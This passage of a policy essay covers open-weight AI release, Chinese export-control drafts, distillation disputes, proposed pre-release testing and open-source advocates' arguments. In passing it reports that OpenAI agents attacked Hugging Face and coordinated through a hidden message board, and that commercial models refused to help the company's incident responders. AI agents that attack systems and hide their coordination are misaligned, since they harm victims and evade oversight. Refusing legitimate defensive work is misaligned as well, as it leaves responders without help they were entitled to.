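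Under this trade, better cooperation against distillation could lengthen the lag, while regular American releases could shorten it. If companies released versions a year behind their best models, to take a hypothetical schedule, they would add little to the general ability Chinese developers already offer. They would still give businesses an American alternative to Chinese models, which is one of the institute's main aims. Versions only two months behind would be ahead of the current open frontier.

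Companies might also agree to wait without a law requiring it. In June 2026, U.S. Representative Latta proposed an amendment that would exempt companies from antitrust law when they coordinate delays for the sole purpose of reducing AI security risks. Such an agreement could stop one American developer from publishing while the others wait, though a company that refused to join could still publish first. Closed developers might also use the agreement to pressure a cheaper open competitor into waiting, so a court or regulator would need to check that safety was the only purpose.

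## China's own limits on release and the prospects for agreement

A Chinese waiting period could delay the release of Kimi and GLM, which an American one can't do. If Chinese companies had stopped releasing weights and Amazon's Ergo had been the best open model left, open models would have trailed the frontier in general ability by about six months in early December 2026, instead of three. The lag might have been longer, because some American developers build on Chinese weights. About a quarter of the computing behind Cursor's Composer 2 went into its Kimi base, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

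### The discussions in Beijing

In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, including unreleased ones (carried in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, which Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. According to the report, the limits under discussion covered both open and closed models but might apply only to future ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who can fund AI start-ups.

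The Financial Times's sources said the ministry had discussed limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights while still letting them use hosted models, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. A limit on foreign downloads alone would be very hard to enforce, because anyone in China could download the weights and post them on a foreign site. For the limit to work, companies would have to stop publishing the weights or give them only to a few trusted Chinese customers.

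Chinese legal experts had proposed something close to that in May. In a summary published by a Supreme People's Court journal, they suggested that basic open-source tools should need only a simple filing, while more advanced ones should have to pass a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models from the public or restrict them to domestic use.

Two of Reuters' sources said officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Claude Mythos against China. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests another motive, that the Chinese government wants the kind of control over releases that Washington has been developing with American companies.

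### The October draft

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) describes the draft's annex. A company would need a licence to export a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- training used at least 10²⁶ calculations, the same figure as in the FRONTIER Act
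- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

Chan (2026) notes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the size limit. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, does not. Unlike a fixed size limit, the ranking test adjusts as models improve, but it depends on the choice of benchmark, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's fall on a revised index showed.

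The draft treats the ways of supplying a model abroad very differently, as China's commerce ministry explained to reporters the same day.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New publication of weights | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Small version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
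| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence required, but it can be automatic |

The draft therefore covers new open weights but would hardly delay them. The ministry says companies with automatic licences could in effect export as soon as they file, and that it wants to support open-source development. The draft is much milder than the limits on downloads discussed in July. But once publication requires even an automatic licence, officials could later add a real review without building a new system.

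Only a registration requirement has taken effect so far. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list, according to the ministries' Announcement No. 48. Within a week, MiniMax had registered models it had recently published and models it expected to publish, the Chinese financial outlet Yicai (2026) reported. Moonshot waited only a day longer to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights than it had with Kimi K3 in July, so registration doesn't seem to have slowed Moonshot down.

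The draft's outright bans could matter more. They cover technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, while AI-assisted discovery of software flaws would only need a licence. GLM-5.3 can both find flaws and write attacks. The ban would work like a capability threshold for open weights if officials counted a general model's ability to write malware as banned technology, but it would not affect the leading open models if officials applied it only to purpose-built malware tools. The ministry's answers don't make clear which interpretation it intends. Public comment closed on 15 November.

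### Why Chinese companies publish, and why they might stop

Publishing model weights has won Chinese models a large following abroad. Fudan University counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 from Meta's Llama. Publishing weights also lets companies short of chips, such as Moonshot, rely on other companies' computers to serve users.

The Chinese government has diplomatic reasons to support open release. The commerce ministry presents open AI as help for developing countries, and promises to ease technology exports that help members of the World AI Cooperation Organization build AI capacity. A long compulsory delay would weaken that offer and undercut Z.ai's pitch that customers can't rely on American models.

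Chinese companies hold models back mainly for revenue. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all keep some models closed. Alibaba launched its flagship, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025 only as a hosted service. Moonshot and DeepSeek have been more willing to release the weights of their best models.

The government is also trying to keep AI technology and talent in China. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up. Bloomberg reported that it also requires leading AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad (cited in Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). Publishing a model's weights and a detailed technical report gives away some of what these measures protect. The October draft suggests that officials still think wide adoption is worth that loss.

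That judgement could change if Chinese models catch up. American laboratories, which have little to learn from a model three months behind their own, could learn a lot from one that was ahead. Security would also become a stronger reason to keep models closed. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity firm 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos. The government would have much more reason to keep such a model closed than it had with Kimi K3, which did poorly at writing exploits. If the lag became very short, the Chinese government might therefore act to lengthen it.

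### Chinese views of the American measures

Fudan University's commentary, published in May, calls the American campaign against distillation a double standard. It notes that Stanford and Berkeley researchers trained early open models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. It argues that American companies want the government to protect their investments, and that distillation can't supply the efficient model designs DeepSeek is known for.

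These are good reasons not to treat all distillation as theft, but they are weaker against the allegations about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic disclosed much larger campaigns after the commentary came out. The commentary also acknowledges that American measures could hurt Chinese developers in the short term by raising the cost of late-stage training and causing a shortage of good synthetic data. In the longer term, it expects the measures to push those developers towards more fundamental innovation.

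Chinese officials describe China's export controls as routine and not aimed at any country. Cui Fan, a trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), defends them more pointedly. Cui says that certain countries restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology, and that an updated list stops them from "cherry-picking" the best technology.

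China could use the new list to retaliate, in addition to export bans like the one it imposed on ten American companies in June. For example, it could refuse licences to install Chinese models on American companies' servers. It couldn't use published weights this way, because it has no way to let everyone except Americans download them.

### What the September summit produced

President Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026. The two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to begin talks on AI, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they set up a dialogue and a channel for telling each other about incidents involving advanced AI, though Chan describes the channel as still in preparation in mid-October. They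 had also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

None of these steps limits the publication of weights. For open models, an incident channel would be most useful before publication, while the developer can still change its plans. If the American and British tests of Kimi K3 had found something alarming, the two governments would have had only four days to discuss the published results before Moonshot released the weights.

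There is some common ground for a broader agreement. China's commerce ministry says the country wants to work with others on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control, provided they treat it as an equal. The ministry specifically mentions the danger of non-state groups obtaining tools that write malicious code. American officials share this concern, and open weights are an obvious way for such groups to get those tools.

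### Testing before release, and how to check it

Under one possible agreement, developers in the United States and China would test their models for dangerous biological and hacking skills before publishing the weights. Dario Amodei has called for testing on a global scale, but an agreement could start with the few companies that release the most capable open models.

The developer might first give both governments a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Each government would then run its own tests, including further training to see what an attacker could bring out. They would tell each other only whether the model stayed below an agreed threshold, so neither would have to reveal its test questions about weapons or the software flaws it knows of. If the model passed, the developer would publish the weights, and anyone could check them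 against the fingerprint.

An agreement like this would be easier to verify than a limit on training, which a company could break in secret. Everyone can see when a company publishes weights, and the other government can then repeat the tests on them. It would probably discover a dishonest result, though too late for the model to be recalled. The government still couldn't tell whether a company had built a dangerous model and kept it private.

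Letting a foreign government train the weights before release would be a large concession for a closed developer, but a smaller one for a company like Moonshot that planned to publish them within weeks. Moonshot would mainly lose time and a short period of secrecy. It might still refuse to send the weights to an American agency. Testers could instead train the model on servers in a third country, though someone would have to protect that copy.

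An agreement covering only open weights would be hard to reach because it would restrict China more than the United States. Chinese companies publish the leading open models, while Mythos, the American model Chinese officials fear most, is closed. China would probably want something in return, such as limits on how the United States uses Mythos, warnings about flaws the model finds in Chinese software, or access to chips.

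An agreement between two countries also wouldn't bind developers anywhere else, who could still publish first.

### Whether chip controls help or hurt

Those who see chip controls as bargaining power can point to how much Chinese companies, and Moonshot in particular, depend on foreign computing. The United States could offer licences for overseas computing to companies that submit their models for testing and wait for the results.

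Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what the controls are for. By the earlier estimate, losing rented chips would delay Chinese developers by two to three months. If the United States restored access to the chips in return for a three-month wait, the open-weight lag would be about the same as under the controls, but someone would have tested each model before its release. The trade would be good for people worried about misuse but poor for people who want China to stay behind, because the chips would also help Chinese companies build closed models.

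Rented computing would be better for this purpose than chips sold to China. If a company published a model without waiting, the United States could press data centres to cut off the company's access, but it couldn't take back chips already in China. Chinese buyers have also been avoiding American chips even where licences exist, so an offer to sell more might not be worth much to the Chinese government.

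The opposing argument is that restrictions make China less willing to cooperate and more determined to do without American technology. Any concession on chips would then lose value as Huawei's production grew. Restrictions by one country can also lead the other to retaliate. China Money Network reported that after the October draft, the trade expert Wendy Cutler warned that it showed how fragile the truce was and that the United States might soon respond with new measures. A shortage of chips also gives Chinese companies a reason to publish quickly, so easing the shortage might make them more willing to wait.

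The record so far doesn't clearly support either side. The September talks went ahead after almost four years of chip controls, and in the same month that American agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Restrictions evidently don't rule out an agreement, but they haven't yet produced one on open weights. The rule on rented chips took effect after the summit, and its February deadline for existing data centres gives the two governments a natural occasion to bargain over computing and testing in the same talks.

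## How open-source advocates have responded

Many of the companies and researchers who build on open weights oppose measures that would delay new open-weight releases. They campaigned most actively in July 2026, just after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and while the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open models.

### Lambert's forecast

On 12 July, four days before the Kimi K3 launch, Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that the American government's most likely step would be to ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. Lambert expected this to happen within six months because open models follow closed ones at a fairly steady distance.

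Lambert expected the government's new reviews of closed models to lead to restrictions on open ones. He predicted that an open model would soon match Claude Mythos, and that once a review had flagged it, officials would find it hard to abandon restrictions they had adopted out of fear. He thought they would raise the permitted level of capability over time, but much more slowly for open models, partly because closed models are easier to secure and their developers lobby better. The executive order then under discussion would probably have covered only Chinese models and government use, but Lambert expected more restrictions to follow.

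Lambert also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit its own business. Lambert says that Anthropic's disclosures about distillation came with strong policy recommendations but little technical evidence, and that the company would gain a great deal if the government banned the Chinese models it complained about. Anthropic has not asked for such a ban, but Lambert argues that it is effectively asking for one, since American products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve.

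Lambert also sees a contradiction in Anthropic's position, arguing that the company should be able to secure its own API if its models are as powerful as it claims, and that it shouldn't offer them through an API at all if they have a truly dangerous skill. Lambert would leave it to the laboratories to stop distillation.

The complaint about evidence is weaker now than it was in July because Anthropic and the US agencies published much more detail in September, though outsiders still can't check most of it. Advocates who make the argument about the API underrate how hard it is to tell distillers from paying customers.

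As of 5 December, the forecast had not come true, with about five weeks left to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo both score above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Raschka's index, and the US government blocked neither. In August it had exempted open models from its review. Lambert had suggested two ways to head off a ban: a broad coalition, and an American open model as good as the Chinese ones. The coalition formed within two weeks, so the warning may have helped prevent a ban.

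Lambert doubts that a ban would make anyone safer. If the models stayed legal in China, criminals could still download them, and only law-abiding users would lose access. Lambert thinks that only a global agreement could cap the capabilities of open models, and that such an agreement is not close.

### The July letter

On 24 July Nvidia published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", with 25 signers, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, names Nvidia and Microsoft as the leaders of the coalition, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does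 not support open-weight AI ban*. Microsoft eventually closed the list at more than 270 companies and organisations.

The letter first argues that open weights let a factory or a university adapt an advanced model without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task, and that they reduce the risk of lock-in to one provider. It accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety because many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. A closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few such models creates single points of failure.

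The letter compares open-weight models to open-source software, but the comparison only partly holds. Maintainers of an open-source program can fix a flaw by publishing a corrected version, which users install to protect themselves. If someone finds a way to remove a model's refusals, the developer can publish a better-protected version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Many examiners should therefore help most with flaws that hurt a model's own users and with the design of later models. They help less against deliberate misuse, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a delay.

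The letter also defends distillation, which surprised Willison. It describes the technique as widely used and part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. It distinguishes this from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", and calls for targeted legal and commercial measures against those efforts instead of sweeping restrictions on distillation. This position is close to Fedasiuk's view of sanctions, but "unlawful" leaves unclear whether the measures should cover distillation through a genuine account.

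The signers ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They don't say at what level of danger a restriction would no longer be premature.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

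Amodei also supports ending sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cracking down on smuggling, and deterring industrial-scale distillation. He supports mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its call for targeted measures on distillation. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he says a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case.

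If attackers needed six months on average and defenders three years (both numbers are invented), and each side's chance of finishing stayed constant over time, defenders who started at the same time as attackers would finish first only one time in seven. Software favours defenders more, because they can write a patch in days and send it to millions of computers. Someone could therefore accept the letter's argument as it applies to hacking but reject it for biology.

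Amodei wants testing to answer such questions. But a test before release can only measure how much a model helps an attacker, not how fast a country could produce and distribute a vaccine, so even good tests would leave part of this disagreement unresolved.

Amodei also doesn't say in his reply what should happen to an open model that fails testing. If its developer has no fix that still works once the weights are public, a failed test could amount to a ban on that model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei does point to early research by Anthropic and AE Studio on safer ways to train open models.

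### The Hugging Face investigation

Advocates often cite the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the company's staff investigated using GLM-5.2 because commercial models refused to help. The commercial providers' filters couldn't distinguish the staff from attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

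With GLM-5.2, the team did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model privately also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

People have drawn different lessons from Hugging Face's experience. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, used the case to argue for fewer limits on American models, which would help closed developers too. Hugging Face was more cautious in its disclosure, saying that the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models and advising defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident.

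Hugging Face didn't know that the attackers were OpenAI's agents when it published its disclosure. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an editorial letter from DeepLearning.AI, uses the incident to reverse the usual argument, since a closed model caused the harm and an open one helped contain it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks closed models are safe by default. It doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers, because the attack didn't involve an open model.

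The Hugging Face case is better evidence about delay. GLM-5.2 had been out for only about a month when the company's responders needed it. A two-month waiting period, or a chip shortage that delayed Z.ai by as long, would have left them with an older open model, and nobody has reported whether that would have been good enough. Closed providers could solve part of the problem by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them, but those teams would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

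### Concentration of power

The most common objection to lengthening the lag is that it would give closed developers more power over everyone else. Founders and investors in Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) feared that a ban on Chinese models would leave them dependent on one or two suppliers while their AI costs were rising. Michele Catasta of Replit, a company that builds on other developers' models, wants Chinese models to keep pressure on prices. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* predicts that restrictions would hurt start-ups by forcing them to buy from the companies that had lobbied for the restrictions.

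A longer lag would weaken this competition without ending it. If open models were six months behind instead of three, a start-up could still use one and pay only to run it, which would limit what closed developers could charge for everything except their newest abilities. How much the extra delay matters depends on the product. A company that sorts invoices may hardly notice, while one that sells a coding assistant could lose its customers to a rival with the latest model.

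Open weights also spread the use of AI more widely than they spread control over its development. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that volunteers can write open-source software, but training a model takes expensive hardware and energy. If the distillation claims are right, the closed companies are paying part of that cost. The supply of open models therefore depends on a few developers and their funders, who can stop publishing, as Alibaba has with some of its best models.

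Astral Codex Ten still argues that ownership matters because, if AI becomes central to the economy, people who can own a model would be much freer than people who can only rent one under a company's rules. That is a reason to want good open models, but it doesn't show how soon after frontier models they need to arrive.

### Commercial self-interest

Others share Lambert's suspicion of the closed developers' motives. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that Sacks and other critics saw a risk of regulatory capture. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal.

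Many of the signers have money at stake as well. More open models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips. Lambert (2026) explained in *Interconnects* in November that Nvidia also wants to avoid depending on a few large customers that could design their own chips. The letter's request for more computing power for start-ups would help Nvidia too. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models. DoorDash, which signed, uses Chinese models without paying their developers. Lambert's own publication, Interconnects AI, is also among the signers.

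OpenAI's position is harder to explain, since it sells closed models and had warned about open ones that same week. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may not want the government deciding which models companies can offer. Officials had already asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. An OpenAI spokesperson said the two positions were compatible, and that advances in Chinese models are a reason for national testing, not an argument against openness.

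Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, finds self-interest on every side, including among academics who depend on open models for their research. A company's motives are a reason to check its factual claims carefully, but readers can't tell from them which side is right. A company's position is more informative when it accepts a policy that would cost it money. Mandatory testing would slow Anthropic's own releases, for example, whereas chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would mostly slow its competitors.

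### Independent research

Researchers outside the companies that keep their weights closed need access to a model's weights to retrain it, study its internal workings or test how its safety training fails. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The Open Source Initiative adds that American restrictions would only make it harder for American researchers to examine models that everyone else could still use.

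Lambert (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument in *Lessons from the hacks*. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shared information through a hidden message board, and Lambert wants outsiders to study how training produces such behaviour. That requires training models at large scale, which outsiders can do only with open weights. Lambert thinks the public is lucky that open models are only three to nine months behind the frontier.

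By that measure, adding a few months to the current lag would delay research but not prevent it. The delay would do the most harm to research on problems that appear only in the newest models, because the companies that made those models would be the only ones able to study them during the extra months. Giving vetted researchers early access to the weights, as the Centre for Future Generations proposed, would shorten their wait, but it would not help a student or a small laboratory without the right connections.

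A ban on using Chinese models would be much worse for research than a delay, because it would be permanent. People in this debate often conflate the two, and open-source advocates usually argue against a ban rather than a delay.

### Services that can be withdrawn

Customers can lose access to a closed model at any time. The clearest example is the June order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 19 days. Lambert and Xu, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, cited that order a week later as a sign of how eager Washington had become to regulate AI. By contrast, the Open Source Initiative notes that users of an open model can keep one version, inspect it and run it on a computer with no internet connection.

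Released weights cannot be withdrawn. This protects customers whose supplier might cut them off, but it also protects criminals, and no rule can fully separate the two groups. A delay is a partial compromise because a company can still keep an older open model as a backup, which would be weaker than the model it lost but better than having none.

This objection is therefore stronger against rules on using published models than against rules on when developers may publish. It applies only indirectly to chip controls, which delay the next open model but don't take existing models away from people who have them.

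### Ceding the field to China

Some advocates argue that restrictions would hand the market for open models to China. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* cites GLM-5.2, which it says came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) expect start-ups and researchers around the world to build on whichever open models are cheap and easy to modify, so the country that supplies those models would provide the foundations of the world's AI systems. Their employer, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in such start-ups and signed the letter.

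This is a good argument against an American waiting period that Chinese developers could ignore, but not against measures that slow Chinese developers, such as chip controls and action against distillation. Those measures should make American open models more competitive. Amodei mainly fears a powerful model in the hands of an authoritarian state, so he cares less about the contest over open models than about who has the strongest model of any kind.

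Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing faces the same difficulty as a waiting period unless China adopts it too. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because doing so is in its interest.

### Waiting for evidence of harm

The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Lambert has tried to apply this standard to hacking. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* conceded that an open model with Mythos's abilities would be a more concrete risk than those behind earlier scares. But by early autumn, GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for over a month with little public sign of new damage, and Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April.

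A wave of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software such as PHP and GitLab, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier claim but was "nervous" about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes the software industry now faces. Lambert also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, to use the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, a criminal would still have to lure people to a malicious website.

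A few quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but victims often discover or disclose attacks late. The October disclosures are also inconclusive. They show that people are finding more flaws, which can be good news if defenders find them first, but not how much of the increase came from open models.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and worries about superintelligent AI, also prefers to wait, but for political reasons. He expects open models to cause a serious incident eventually and the government to overreact when they do. He considers campaigning for restrictions before then a waste of political capital. He argues that most would-be bioterrorists are incompetent, and that AI would make small attacks somewhat worse before it made enormous ones possible, so governments would get a warning.

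This plan's weakness is that a ban after the first attack would not recall the model that made it possible. The plan works best if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Astral Codex Ten admits that biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack before a large one. The plan also relies on the open-weight lag, which Astral Codex Ten puts at about six months, to give closed developers time to see some dangers coming, so a longer lag would make it safer to wait for evidence.

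### Where advocates disagree

Advocates of open weights generally oppose a ban but disagree about testing and delay. The Open Source Initiative wants a "more mindful approach" to releasing models, and favours labelling and evaluating them over excluding them. When officials met companies to discuss the federal review, a representative of the American developer Reflection AI asked for exemptions for open models based on their capabilities, which suggests that a sufficiently capable open model might not qualify.

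In *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, given to a Senate committee in July, Ramzanali (2026) argues that the government should require tests before deployment and make developers reduce the risks they find, in ways that suit open models as well as closed ones. This would delay publication for at least as long as the tests took. But Ramzanali insists that no testing requirement should lead to a ban on open-weight models.

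Others reject restrictions of either kind. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, accepts that attackers can strip an open model's safety training and train it further to hack. Saxe still wants American labs to publish more open weights, arguing that defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips and control the software under attack. Delangue has opposed any American policy that would restrict open models on safety grounds. Lambert thinks advocates should concede nothing on distillation, and expects delays imposed by one country to hold back honest users while attackers get access anyway.

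thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, complains that some advocates oppose even a bill that, by its supporters' account, would put no restrictions on open models and expensive requirements on closed laboratories. thezvi argues that no law can deal with catastrophic risks, including hacking, while letting anyone publish any model as long as it is open. Ramzanali's proposal avoids this conflict only if developers can always find a way to make an open model safe enough to publish.
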